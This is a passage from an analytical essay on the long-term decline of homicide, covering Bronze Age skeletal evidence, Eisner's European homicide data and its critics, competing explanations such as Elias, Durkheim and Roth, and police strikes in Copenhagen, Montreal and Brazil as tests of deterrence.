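Only 65 skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age, so nobody can say precisely when the second rise began, and Baten and colleagues advise caution about that period. The drop from the Chalcolithic to the Early Bronze Age was statistically significant in the Levant and in the region as a whole, but not in Turkey, which supplied two-thirds of all the skeletons. The further drop to the Middle Bronze Age was not significant for the region as a whole in a direct comparison.

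Burial customs could also distort the trend, for instance if some societies buried warriors with more care. Remains from battle sites and royal tombs did have more injuries, and some of the tombs held sacrificed servants. Baten and colleagues still found the Bronze Age fall after adjusting for these sites, and also after adding drought, population, iron weapons and horses to the model.

### European homicide since the thirteenth century

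The most detailed long series on homicide comes from the criminologist Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), which joins about 390 local estimates from more than 90 publications to modern national statistics. The series starts too late to show what happened when Europeans first came under states, but it covers the centuries in which their governments gradually gained control over private violence.

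Most of the older estimates required a historian to count killings in court or coroners' records and then find a population figure. London in 1278 is a good example. Royal judges arrived that year to try serious crimes, and they had to inquire into every killing since the court's last visit, 25 years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145, two of which began with quarrels after a game of chess. If about 40,000 people lived in London, the rate was

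145 ÷ 25 ÷ 40,000 × 100,000 ≈ 15 per 100,000 per year.

The count of 145 killings comes from a careful record, but the population of 40,000 is an estimate. If the true population was 20,000, the rate doubles to 29. An error in the population therefore distorts the rate as much as an error in the number of killings.

The table gives Eisner's averages, in killings per 100,000 people per year. Brackets mark averages of fewer than five estimates.

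| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | (3) | – |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
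| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Eisner estimates that homicide rates fell tenfold to fiftyfold from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. The decline seems to have begun in England and the Low Countries. Scandinavia followed from about 1620, with a faster decline, while much of Italy stayed violent until the late nineteenth century. In the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45, compared with 3.6 in the district of Milan. Rates across western Europe reached their lowest point around 1950, then rose until the early 1990s.

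Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War in 1630, a decade into Scandinavia's steepest fall, but homicide rates leave out its battlefield dead.

Most of the fall came from men killing fewer men. In the regions where historians recorded victims' sex, women were about 7 per cent of victims before 1600, when the overall rate was around 30 killings per 100,000 people. In the eighteenth century they were 27 per cent of victims, and the overall rate was around 3. Killings of women therefore fell from about 2.1 to 0.8 per 100,000 people, while killings of men fell from about 28 to 2.2.

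Killings within the family fell less than other kinds. Their share of all killings was usually under 10 per cent in the Middle Ages but 55 per cent in England in the 1850s and 1860s. Killings in public fights between men who knew each other, often over an insult and often after drinking, largely disappeared. In sixteenth-century Arras, in what is now northern France, 45 per cent of recorded killings took place in or just outside a tavern.

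The rich may have given up violence more completely than the poor. Nobles made up about 4 per cent of the population of fourteenth-century Venice, but they committed 22 per cent of recorded assaults and 4 per cent of murders. In modern countries, serious violence is much more common among the poor. Eisner thinks elites withdrew from violence as overall rates fell, but his evidence is limited to a few scattered studies.

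He also notes that early courts missed many killers. In Amsterdam, a comparison with records of inspected bodies suggests that perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to trial. As courts improved, they recorded a larger share of killings, which would make the real fall bigger than the measured one.

Better medicine has the opposite effect. About half the homicide victims in mid-nineteenth-century New York lived for at least a day after the attack, and modern doctors could probably save most people with such wounds. Better treatment might therefore have halved the homicide rate, but nearly all of that reduction would have come after the late nineteenth century, when rates in northern Europe were already low.

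### What survives the attack on the data

Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers?*, reviewed Eisner's database, which had by then grown to 823 local estimates from 115 case studies. They argue that the large number of data points gives a false impression of knowledge. For England, almost no records between about 1350 and 1559 are good enough to yield a homicide rate. In Eisner's table, the English rate drops from 23 to 7 across that gap, so the largest part of the English fall occurs in a period with almost no evidence.

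The sources also count different things. Coroners' lists count bodies, trial records count defendants, and the banishment books of German towns count suspects who had often fled. The German and Swiss average drops from 37 to 16 in the fifteenth century, but Eisner himself thinks this mostly reflects a switch from banishment books to trial records. Legal definitions changed too. Until 1734, manslaughter in Sweden could include accidental deaths, and the narrower definition that followed helped lower Stockholm's rate.

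Schwerhoff and colleagues also found historians choosing high estimates of medieval homicide rates over low ones. For Nuremberg, one historian calculated rates of 20 to 65 using only the years in which clerks had recorded a killing. The average over 80 years is 7.5 if we include the years in which they recorded other crimes but no killings, but Eisner's database lists 20.

Oxford's famous rate of 110 has a similar origin. The historian who calculated it had coroners' rolls for six years. He dropped the first and last years, which had fewer killings, because he thought their records were incomplete. That left four years of deaths in a town of about 6,000 people.

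The population figures may be the weakest part of the data. The database uses estimates of about 12,000 people for Hertfordshire and 28,000 for Sussex in the late sixteenth century, but later demographic work puts them at 58,000 and 103,000. With the larger populations, Hertfordshire's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century drops from 17.4 to 3.6, and Sussex's from 8.9 to 2.4. Those rates are not far above the English average for the eighteenth century. If other counties need similar corrections, either most of England's fall in homicide must have happened earlier, in the years without usable records, or the medieval rates are too high as well.

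Some errors go the other way. The database uses a population of 17,000 for Augsburg from 1338 to 1399, although the plague of 1349 killed perhaps a third of the city. Its rates for the years after the plague are therefore probably too low.

Eisner's defence predates this critique but applies to much of it. In 2001 he argued that the agreement among estimates from many countries, kinds of court and historians "cannot plausibly be interpreted as a result of systematic distortion". In 2003 he added that errors of 50 or 60 per cent matter little when the change is tenfold or more. The sociologist Wolfgang Knöbl similarly argues that critics have to explain why the mistakes would all exaggerate the fall.

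Schwerhoff and colleagues have partly met that challenge. If historians in different countries shared a habit of preferring high medieval figures, they would exaggerate the fall in each country, and agreement between their estimates would prove little. But Schwerhoff and colleagues haven't shown that the habit is strong enough to produce the whole trend. Eisner's average homicide rate for Europe is 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 1.4 in the twentieth. Even if the medieval figure is three times too high and modern medicine would have saved half the victims, the comparable medieval rate would be about 5, still almost four times the modern one.

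Eisner has a second body of evidence that avoids the worst problems. *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, a set of his slides from about 2014, describes his study of violent deaths among 1,513 European rulers between 600 and 1800. Historians usually know how many rulers there were and how they died, so missing court rolls and bad population estimates have little effect on the results. Killings of rulers became much rarer over the period. But rulers faced unusual dangers, and their safety is only indirect evidence about everyone else's.

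Even the critics accept that killing declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, at least in places with good records, including Stockholm, Amsterdam, Frankfurt and parts of England. The decline was uneven even in these places. Frankfurt's rate rose from 7.5 at the start of the eighteenth century to 11 in the middle, then fell to 2 in the second half. In parts of industrial Scotland and northern England, rates rose again for decades in the early nineteenth century.

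Cologne kept a register of violent and suspicious deaths, so its figures are among the most reliable in Germany. The recorded rate was 10.7 in 1468–81, 13.3 in 1574–82, 7.1 in 1604–20 and 8 in 1699–1718. The rate for Germany and Switzerland was around 1 in the later twentieth century, which suggests a roughly tenfold fall, mostly after 1700. There was no clear long-term decline in Cologne in the two centuries before 1700. In most of Europe before 1600, the rate was probably several times what it is today, but the surviving records are too poor to show whether it was rising or falling.

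## Competing explanations for the fall in homicide

If homicide in western Europe did fall severalfold between the late Middle Ages and 1950, several explanations could fit the decline. States took firmer control of force during those centuries, but Europeans also opened schools, reformed their churches, traded more and learned to treat wounds. To choose between these explanations, we need to ask which countries, social groups and kinds of killing should have changed first under each one.

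### Elias and the taming of the nobles

Historians of crime most often explain the fall with a theory that the German sociologist Norbert Elias published in *The Civilizing Process* in 1939. In Eisner's account of the theory, medieval nobles were warriors, but in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries kings became strong enough to monopolise force, and nobles had to seek advancement at court instead. A courtier who drew his sword over an insult would lose out to one who hid his anger and planned ahead. Restraint became a habit and then a mark of good breeding, and other classes copied it. Growing trade also rewarded self-control, because merchants depended on strangers for their living and would lose business by fighting them.

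If Elias is right, nobles should have become peaceful before everyone else. The evidence for this is scattered but mostly favourable. In one sample of European nobles, mainly from the north-west, about 30 per cent of the men died in battle before 1550 and under 5 per cent afterwards. In Amsterdam, according to the historian Pieter Spierenburg, homicide fell after 1620 because wealthy churchgoers gave up violence, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. In Sardinia, where homicide was still high, the 6,000 or so nobles committed 51 recorded killings between 1767 and 1789. That is 37 per 100,000 per year, about the same as the rate for the whole population.

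But the rich were also the first to buy books and educate their sons, so a theory based on schooling would predict the same order of events.

Elias's theory also implies that homicide should have fallen earliest under the strongest kings, but the evidence fits this prediction poorly. Eisner's survey had too little data to show a trend in France, which had the most famous royal court. Where he does have data, the decline began earliest in England and the Low Countries. England had small armed forces and no centralised bureaucracy, and the Low Countries were a loose association of largely independent units. Italian cities had one police officer for every 145 to 800 residents, a surprisingly large force for the time. Yet Rome in the late sixteenth century had a homicide rate of 30 to 70 per 100,000, compared with 3 to 10 in a typical English county.

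A defender of Elias could reply that a monopoly on force doesn't require many police. The English crown had claimed sole authority over homicide cases since the Normans, long before most continental rulers did. England and the Netherlands were also leading commercial economies, which fits what Elias said about trade. *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence* (Eisner 2001) concluded that the timing of the fall in homicide supported much of Elias's framework. But that timing supports his argument about trade better than his argument about kings, and a central AI enforcer would supply only force.

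The best evidence that enforcement reduced homicide may be a change in how courts treated killers. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and remained respectable. Between about 1480 and 1530, after long disputes, Zurich stopped accepting the defence of honour as an excuse, and by 1600 families in Germany rarely settled killings privately. The historian Xavier Rousseaux thinks this tougher approach helped reduce homicide, and the dates are plausible for much of the continent. But they don't fit Swedish towns, where historians found no increase in state intervention to match the steep fall in homicide after about 1630.

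Harsher punishment is a less likely cause. Eisner collected records of executions from 17 places and found that the execution rate fell along with the homicide rate. This shows that homicide could keep falling without a rise in executions. It doesn't rule out deterrence, because a fall in murders would also reduce the number of murderers to execute.

### Schools, churches and workshops

Eisner accepts the last step of Elias's theory, in which people become more restrained, but argues that much of this restraint came from schools, religious reformers and the routines of manufacturing work.

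To test the effect of reading, he compared homicide rates with the number of printed books per person in 13 European regions between 1450 and 1800. Homicide fell as book production rose, and differences in book production accounted statistically for 54 per cent of the differences in homicide. But almost anything that grew steadily over those 350 years would show a similar pattern. Comparing places at the same date avoids this problem. In the 1880s, southern Italy had much more homicide than the north and lower literacy. But the south was also more rural and less industrial, so literacy may not explain the difference in homicide.

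Protestantism could explain why homicide fell early in England, the Netherlands and Sweden and late in Italy, but it does not explain the early fall in Brussels, which remained Catholic. The recorded homicide rate there fell from about 20 in the fifteenth century to 10 in the sixteenth and 4 or 5 in the seventeenth, close to the rate in Protestant Amsterdam. If religion helped, it was probably through the discipline that both Catholic and Protestant churches imposed, including schooling and closer supervision of private life. Governments were issuing many rules about drinking, feasts and church attendance in the same period, so the church's influence is hard to separate from the state's.

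Work routines can explain even less of the early decline. Sweden was still overwhelmingly rural when its homicide rate collapsed.

### Honour and group loyalty

About forty years before Elias, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that homicide declines as groups lose their hold over their members. *Explaining the Long-Term Trend in Violent Crime* (Thome, 2007) sets out the reasoning. In a society of clans, castes or close religious communities, the group matters more than any individual. An insult to one member dishonours the rest, who may have a duty to take revenge. As people specialise in different kinds of work and deal with more outsiders, this duty weakens and they come to value individuals in general, including those who offend them. Unlike Elias, who thought people learned to hold back their anger, Durkheim thought they had less reason to be angry.

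Durkheim's account fits the details of many killings better. Oechen was defending his family's name, and his judges accepted that he had a duty to do so. In early modern Scandinavia, fights often followed a routine of challenges, blows to the ears, drinking and temporary reconciliation. Men who followed such customs weren't simply losing control. Killings in fights of this kind also declined the most.

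Durkheim's explanation is hard to test against Elias's because group loyalty usually weakened as states grew. To separate the two, Thome compared more than 500 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century, all under the same government. He used the birth rate as a rough measure of how traditional and group-centred a county was, though it might also reflect poverty or the number of young people. The birth rate predicted serious assault far better than economic development, urbanisation, ethnic composition or religion did. The comparison shows that violence can vary a great deal under a single monopoly on force, but it can't show what would have happened without one.

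Eisner suggests that honour may have lost its importance partly because state institutions became more reliable. A man with no court to protect him needs a reputation for hitting back, and reputation is Hobbes's third cause of quarrel. If Eisner is right, Durkheim may have described one of the ways a monopoly on force reduces killing.

### Medicine, age and weapons

Medicine improved too late to explain the early decline in European homicide. If doctors had caused the fall by saving more victims, recorded assaults should have stayed high while killings became rarer. Instead, assaults and killings rose and fell together in several Swedish cities in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and their long-term trends in Sweden as a whole remained similar after 1841.

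Medicine matters much more for recent homicide trends than for earlier ones. *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) cites an estimate that the American homicide rate in the late 1990s would have been up to three times higher with the medical care of 1960. Homicide statistics therefore understate how much violence grew after 1960.

Young men commit and suffer a large share of homicides, so a country can become safer because its population ages. Swiss records let us rule this out as the main cause. The rate at which men in their twenties were killed fell by 94 per cent, from 7.1 per 100,000 in 1875–84 to 0.4 in 1955–64. A smaller share of young men in the population could lower the national rate, but it wouldn't by itself cause such a large fall in the rate among young men.

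The effect of weapons is harder to judge. By the late seventeenth century, only the lower classes in Amsterdam still fought with knives, and a century later the custom had almost disappeared. Men may have killed less because they stopped carrying knives, but they may also have stopped because they no longer expected to fight. Gun control came too late to explain much, since Britain introduced its first effective restrictions in 1920, when homicide in England was already rare. Guns had also become more accurate and easier to hide while homicide was falling.

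### Trust in government

*Government Legitimacy, Social Solidarity, and American Homicide in Historical Perspective* (Roth, 2024) puts more weight on what people believe about their rulers and fellow citizens. Roth, a historian, argues that unrelated adults kill each other less when they believe that the government is stable and will protect them, that its officials are honest and fair, that society offers them a respectable place, and that other citizens are on their side. People without these beliefs may feel they have to defend themselves against an insult that others could ignore. Homicide should therefore rise when trust collapses, even if the police are as strong as before.

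The criminologist Gary LaFree found that the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in homicide between 1958 and 2002. But each series had only a few large swings in those 45 years, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Homicide can also affect trust, and Roth himself says that a rise in killing makes people doubt that their government can protect them. The survey question no longer measures trust well either, because Americans now answer largely according to whether their party is in power.

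Roth's more revealing test uses the election of Barack Obama in 2008. In the quarter of counties that had shifted most towards the Republican candidate since 2004, the homicide rate among white adults rose by 1 per cent from 2008 to 2009–10, while in the other counties it fell by 12 per cent. Roth's explanation is that many white residents of the first group regarded Obama's presidency as illegitimate. Homicide among black and Hispanic adults fell in that group, so a general breakdown of policing is an unlikely cause. But this is one short episode, and Roth had no direct measure of what the killers believed.

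Comparisons between countries also link state legitimacy to less violence. Nivette and Eisner (2013), in *Do legitimate polities have fewer homicides?*, found lower homicide in more legitimate states across 65 nations, after adjusting for other common predictors. Their index combined whether a state obeys its own laws, whether its values match those of its citizens, and whether citizens behave as if they consent. *The Belief in State Legitimacy and Homicide* covers 86 countries and reports a strong link between homicide and people's belief in the state's legitimacy, even after adjusting for democracy. Huebert and Brown (2018), in *Due Process and Homicide*, found less crime in states that follow due process, but made only minimal causal claims because high crime can lead governments to violate due process.

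Roth and Durkheim seem to disagree about group loyalty. Homicide fell sharply in New England between 1630 and 1800, but Roth found no matching improvement in courts or policing. He did find growing Protestant and racial solidarity among colonists at war with Native Americans and the French. Durkheim expected strong group feeling to cause violence. Both may be right if loyalty reduces killing within the group and encourages killing outsiders. Two clans would then be less likely to feud once both think of themselves as part of one nation, though the nation may be more willing to attack its neighbours.

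Roth himself presents some of the hardest cases for the legitimacy theory. Catholics in nineteenth-century Ireland and enslaved African Americans had good reason to reject their rulers, yet they killed one another at lower rates than their oppressors did. He suggests that solidarity among the oppressed might explain this. If so, trust among subjects can partly substitute for trust in government.

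### Killing rose while states grew

Homicide rose across western Europe after about 1960, although states had more police and control over daily life than ever before. In Eisner's data for 14 countries, the average rate rose from a low of 0.71 to a peak of 1.78 around 1992. The increase was mainly in public violence among young men, which had also fallen most in the previous century. In England and Wales, the risk of being killed rose five- to sevenfold for men aged 20 to 40 between the 1950s and the 1990s. Killings within families declined.

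Some of Elias's followers call this rise a "decivilizing process". Eisner objects that the term describes the rise without explaining it, and the rise came while states were expanding, trade was growing and Europe was mostly at peace. Economic hardship doesn't explain it either. The rise began more than a decade before the 1973 oil crisis and also occurred in Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland, where there is no evidence of growing inequality.

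Eisner thinks Western culture shifted from self-control towards self-expression and then partly back. Ideas spread quickly across borders, which would explain why so many countries changed direction at about the same time. But he has few numbers to support this and describes it as tentative. Thome instead blames the rise on a more selfish kind of individualism and a weakening monopoly on force, for which he cites private security firms and declining trust in government. Much of his evidence concerns globalisation from the 1970s onwards, after the rise had begun. He also assumed that violence had started a lasting upward trend, but homicide in most of western Europe was already falling again. In Italy it dropped by more than 60 per cent between 1991 and 2001.

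The rise in homicide weakens any claim that a stronger state always means less killing. But the rise was small compared with the earlier decline, and even at its peak the average homicide rate was far below the medieval estimates. The evidence would fit an explanation in which the state prevents very high rates of killing, while culture and trust move the rate up and down at a low level.

The United States is a problem for that idea, because it has one of the world's most powerful governments but much more homicide than western Europe. Its murder rate was about 10 per 100,000 people in 1992. OPB's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026) gives a rate of 6.8 for 2021, and Axios' *FBI* (2026) reports that it fell to 4.1 in 2025, matching the lowest in the FBI's records, although health records show slightly lower homicide rates in a few years of the 1950s. Even 4.1 is about three times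 the average for nine west European countries in the early 2000s. The US rate also fell by roughly 40 per cent in four years, much too fast for schooling or slow changes in self-control to explain.

Thome argues that the United States never had a monopoly on force in the European sense, but he also points to ethnic conflict, inequality and limited welfare benefits. Roth's history suggests that the lack of a monopoly is an incomplete explanation. In the first decades after the American Revolution, the northern states probably had the lowest homicide rate in the Western world, under a government far weaker than today's. Roth credits political stability, patriotism, wider voting rights and widespread ownership of farms and shops.

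### Force without acceptance

These theories differ on whether an enforcer that is strong but rejected by its subjects would keep the peace. It should if fear of punishment caused most of the fall in homicide. If trust caused it, the enforcer may achieve little, and using more force could make matters worse. Eisner thinks the long decline in Europe matches the growth of trust better than the growth of coercion. He contrasts northern Europe, where people increasingly accepted the state, with Italy, which had plenty of police but a deep rift between the authorities and the population.

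Dictatorships are harder to interpret. Italy's average homicide rate fell from 4.3 in the 1920s to 1.8 in the 1930s, under Mussolini. Roth counts him as a successful nation builder in his early years, but Italians might also have killed less because they feared the regime. Without a separate measure of what people believed, a supporter of the legitimacy theory can attribute any fall under a dictator to his popularity.

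Thome argues that a monopoly's effectiveness and its legitimacy depend on each other. One reason is that police rely on victims and witnesses. In the toy example of two rivals, an enforcer that caught half of all attackers had to impose a penalty above 2. If its subjects stop reporting attacks and it catches only one attacker in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. In principle, harsher penalties can make up for lost cooperation, but they may also make people even less willing to help.

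An AI enforcer that could monitor its subjects directly would depend less on witnesses. It would still need its subjects' confidence, because a system that expects the enforcer to favour its rival can't count on protection from an attack and so still has a reason to strike first.

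## What happens to violence when enforcement suddenly rises or falls

In Europe, enforcement grew slowly alongside schooling, trade and trust, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced killing. Sudden changes in enforcement make a better test because if a city's police stop work overnight, its people still have the same education, habits and quarrels as the day before.

### How much punishment deterrence needs

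The toy example of two rivals assumed that the enforcer never punished an innocent party, but real enforcers make mistakes. Suppose an attack gains 1. The enforcer punishes a guilty agent with probability *p* and an innocent one with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*. An attacker then expects 1 − *pF*, and an agent that holds back expects −*qF*. Restraint pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > 1.

If the enforcer punishes 80 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of innocent agents, the penalty has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. If the share of attackers punished falls to 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 10. If the enforcer punishes attackers and innocent agents equally often, no penalty will deter anyone, because behaving well gives no protection.

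Accurate detection can therefore replace harsh punishment, and it also harms innocent agents much less. An agent that never attacks loses an average of about 0.14 to mistaken punishment under the accurate enforcer, compared with 1 under the inaccurate one, which is as much as an attack would gain. Mass arrests such as El Salvador's create the same risk of punishing the innocent on a national scale.

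Denmark greatly expanded its DNA database of offenders. Being in the database makes a person easier to catch after a later crime but doesn't lengthen the sentence. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø) uses the timing of the expansion to compare otherwise similar people. Registration raised the chance that police would identify a reoffender by only 3 to 4 percentage points, but it cut reoffending over the following year by up to 42 per cent.

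### More police, fewer killings

Cities often hire police because crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make the police look useless. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this problem in two ways, using data on 242 large American cities from 1981 to 2018. The first method used federal hiring grants, whose timing had little to do with local crime after adjusting for which departments had applied. The second used two separate counts of each city's police to correct for errors in the data, which can hide much of the effect of police. Both methods compared cities in the same state and year, and adjusted for population, income and city budgets.

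They found that every 10 to 17 additional officers prevent about one homicide a year. The grants explain only a small part of police hiring, and the second method would not remove the bias if cities could hire quickly in response to crime. But the two methods have different weaknesses and give similar answers.

The extra police seem to have reduced crime mainly through deterrence. Each additional officer prevented roughly 18 to 24 serious crimes, while arrests for serious crimes fell by 1 to 1.6 per added officer. Those arrests should have risen if the police had mainly reduced crime by locking up more offenders. Larger forces also didn't solve a noticeably larger share of homicides, so visible officers on the street may have mattered more than detective work.

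Each extra officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, or roughly 120 to 220 for each homicide prevented. Relative to population, the fall in homicide was about twice as large for Black residents as for white residents. But Black residents also bore 2.5 to 3 times as much of the increase in arrests for drug possession and liquor violations.

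Mastrobuoni, an economist, found much less deterrence when he studied robbery. Shift changes disrupted police patrols and made a robbery 30 per cent less likely to lead to an arrest, but robbers didn't exploit these gaps, perhaps because they didn't know about them. He estimates that arresting repeat offenders explains about two-thirds of the effect of police on robbery.

### Seven months without police

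On 19 September 1944, the German occupiers disbanded the Danish police and sent many of the officers to Germany. Trolle (1945), a state prosecutor in Copenhagen, describes the period that followed in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"). The courts and prisons remained open. From late October, an improvised watch corps of several hundred untrained men patrolled the city's streets and arrested people they caught in the act, but nobody could properly investigate other crimes.

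Trolle's figures for reported robberies show a very large rise:

| Period | Robberies per month | Of which political |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 1 | – |
| 1943 | about 10 | – |
| November 1944 | about 100 | not separated |
| January 1945 | 206 | about 50 |
| February 1945 | 219 | about 60 |
| March 1945 | 161 | about 60 |
| April 1945 | 96 | about 40 |

Even without the political cases, there were about 16 times as many robberies in February 1945 as in an average month of 1943. The true increase may have been larger, because many victims saw no point in reporting a crime, and some robbers threatened to kill anyone who reported them. Thefts also rose. Insurance claims tripled immediately after the arrests, then settled at about twice the 1943 level, though some were probably fraudulent.

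The courts responded with much heavier sentences, but these didn't make up for the missing police. Trolle concluded that a good chance of being caught deters criminals more than a severe penalty they will probably escape. The deterrence condition gives the same result. But the risk of arrest had been small even in 1943, when the police solved only 13 of the 116 robberies reported to them. Either that risk was enough to deter most robbers, or patrols prevented robberies in ways that the share of solved cases doesn't measure.

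The war makes it impossible to attribute the whole rise to the loss of the police. Robbery had already increased tenfold between 1939 and 1943, weapons had become easier to get, and the Germans bought stolen goods and protected some of the criminals who worked for them. No comparable city kept its police. Robberies also fell by more than half between February and April, while the police were still absent. Trolle thought the watch corps did surprisingly well. Newspapers covered its arrests so heavily that the public, and criminals in particular, may have overestimated the risk of being caught, which he called largely a bluff.

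Killings followed a different pattern. Trolle saw no marked rise in non-political murders, although he suspected that people had disguised some as political. In one case, a man had promised three others money to shoot his wealthy father and make it look political. But Trolle writes that the removal of the police let political killers working for the Germans act freely, when they had previously run at least some risk of arrest.

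Most people also went on obeying traffic laws and shop closing hours. Fraud and embezzlement changed little. In *General Prevention*, an analysis of deterrence, the Norwegian law professor Andenaes (1952) points out that victims of these crimes generally know who committed them. A respectable cashier who steals from his employer fears scandal and ruin more than the sentence, and he would face them even without police.

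Reports of rape and other sexual offences didn't rise much, and few women went to hospital after such attacks. Andenaes thinks the threat of punishment has less influence on many sexual offences because they come from strong or abnormal impulses. But Trolle's figures are weak evidence that these offences were unaffected. Victims had even less reason than usual to report them, and the historian Sofie Lene Bak found a significant increase in convictions for sex crimes during the occupation as a whole, according to ScienceNordic.

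### When the police go on strike

Montreal's police strike of 7 October 1969 lasted about 16 hours. Robbers held up six banks and crowds looted around a hundred shops. Taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company they accused of taking their business, and a provincial police officer was shot dead there. A householder also killed a burglar. The strike shows how fast looting can begin when police stop working, but two deaths in one day are too few to support much of a conclusion about homicide.

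Other police strikes led to less disorder. London's police stopped work for a day in August 1918 without any outbreak of lawlessness. A study of strikes in eleven American cities in the 1960s and 1970s found no effect on property crime (reported in Aziani, 2022, *What happens when the police go on strike?*).

The best evidence comes from Brazil, where police strikes are illegal but fairly common. Each state has a Military Police, which patrols the streets, and a Civil Police, which investigates crimes. In February 2017 the Military Police of Espírito Santo stopped work over pay and conditions. In such strikes, officers' wives and other relatives usually block the barracks gates so the officers can claim they can't leave. *Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso 2025) reports that the strike lasted 22 days and cost the state's economy 2.4 billion reais. It closed shops and disrupted public transport,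 schools and health services.

Officials never agreed on the number of dead. The police union counted 215, prosecutors 210 and the state's security department 224. World Politics Review's *Brazil’s Police Strike Crisis Highlights Security Reform Failures* (2017) gives a police figure of 143 killings in ten days. In a state of about 4 million people, any of the first three totals equals an annual rate of around 90 per 100,000, well above Jamaica's in 2022. To find out how many of these people would have died anyway, we need to compare the state with places where the police kept working.

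*When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) uses daily death records to compare states before and during 29 Military Police strikes between 2000 and 2019 with states where the police were at work. Homicides rose by 45 per cent during the strikes, or nearly three extra deaths a day in each affected state. Most of the additional victims were men, and the rise came mainly from shootings in public places. Homicides hadn't been rising beforehand, and traffic deaths didn't increase, so a general breakdown in safety or record-keeping is an unlikely explanation.

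Mancha also examined 194 strikes by the Civil Police and found no significant effect on homicide. In the short run, then, losing patrols matters more than losing detectives. A long absence of detectives could still increase killings, because people might take time to learn that nobody was solving murders.

A police strike in Ceará in 2020 had an even larger effect. It began on 19 February and cut the police presence by roughly half, even after the army sent replacements. Aziani reports that the state averaged 75 homicides a week from 2015 until the strike, 137 and 201 in the two weeks of the strike, and an average of 78 in the four weeks afterwards. He estimates that the strike raised homicide by 110 to 250 per cent relative to a forecast for those weeks, which was below the long-run average because the rate had been falling. A comparison with Alagoas, another violent state in the region,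 confirmed the rise. Covid restrictions began only after the officers had returned.

Gangs probably account for much of this increase. In Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, two gangs were fighting over the drug trade. Mancha matched the names of the dead to court records and found that suspected gang members made up about 70 per cent of the increase in the disputed neighbourhoods. A criminal record is an imperfect sign of gang membership, but the concentration of deaths in these neighbourhoods supports his interpretation. Killing rose less during an earlier strike in Ceará, when one gang dominated.

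Mancha's explanation is close to Hobbes's. A police strike makes an attack less risky for both gangs at once, and neither can trust the other to hold back. Police patrols in Ceará had made attacks riskier, even though the police hadn't ended the rivalry or disarmed either side. But more policing doesn't always calm such rivalries, and some crackdowns on cartels have increased the killing.

### Violence that responds quickly, and violence that doesn't

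*Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022) estimates how two police strikes affected different types of crime. The first, in Ceará around the new year of 2012, lasted six days and took at least 70 per cent of officers off the streets. The second, in Bahia that February, lasted 12 days and removed at least 30 per cent. The paper compares districts in both states with districts in neighbouring states where the police were working. The table shows the change in each crime relative to its usual daily level, with brackets around changes that could easily be due to chance.

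| Crime | Ceará | Bahia |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | +147% | +77% |
| Robbery | +214% | +42% |
| Taking a vehicle by force | +533% | +94% |
| Theft without force | (+23%) | −16% |
| Stealing an unattended vehicle | (+31%) | (−8%) |
| Sexual assault | (−33%) | (+4%) |

The two kinds of vehicle crime make the most useful comparison. An owner has a similar reason to report the loss in either case, so missing reports probably don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a passing patrol can interrupt an armed robbery but is little threat to someone quietly taking a parked car. The figures for sexual assault are much less reliable, for the same reason as in Copenhagen.

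Armed robbery increased quickly in both Denmark and Brazil. Murder also rose quickly in Brazil, where armed rivals were waiting for an opportunity, but ordinary murder in Copenhagen apparently didn't, even after seven months. Few people there had a private enemy they would have killed if not for the police. Removing an enforcer therefore seems most dangerous where organised groups already have weapons and a reason to use them. It has less effect on impulsive offences and on those where the culprit is obvious.

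The strikes also had a larger effect than ordinary changes in police numbers would predict. By Guerra's rough estimates, a 10 per cent cut in policing during a strike raised murder by about 15 or 16 per cent, while the American research he cites implies a change of 1 to 9 per cent. Guerra concludes that losing police increases crime by more than gaining police reduces it. But a strike is public, so criminals all learn of it at once and know that their rivals have too, which means we can't use these figures to predict the effect of a slightly weaker enforcer.

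### Places where control came and went

Police strikes end in days or weeks, but in the highlands of what is now Papua New Guinea, a state imposed peace for a generation and then lost much of its control. Clans of the Enga people fought frequent wars there until Australian patrol officers extended their authority, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s. The wars then largely stopped, even though a few officers with small police detachments were responsible for tens of thousands of people. The officers also judged disputes on the spot, so clans could end a feud without appearing weak.

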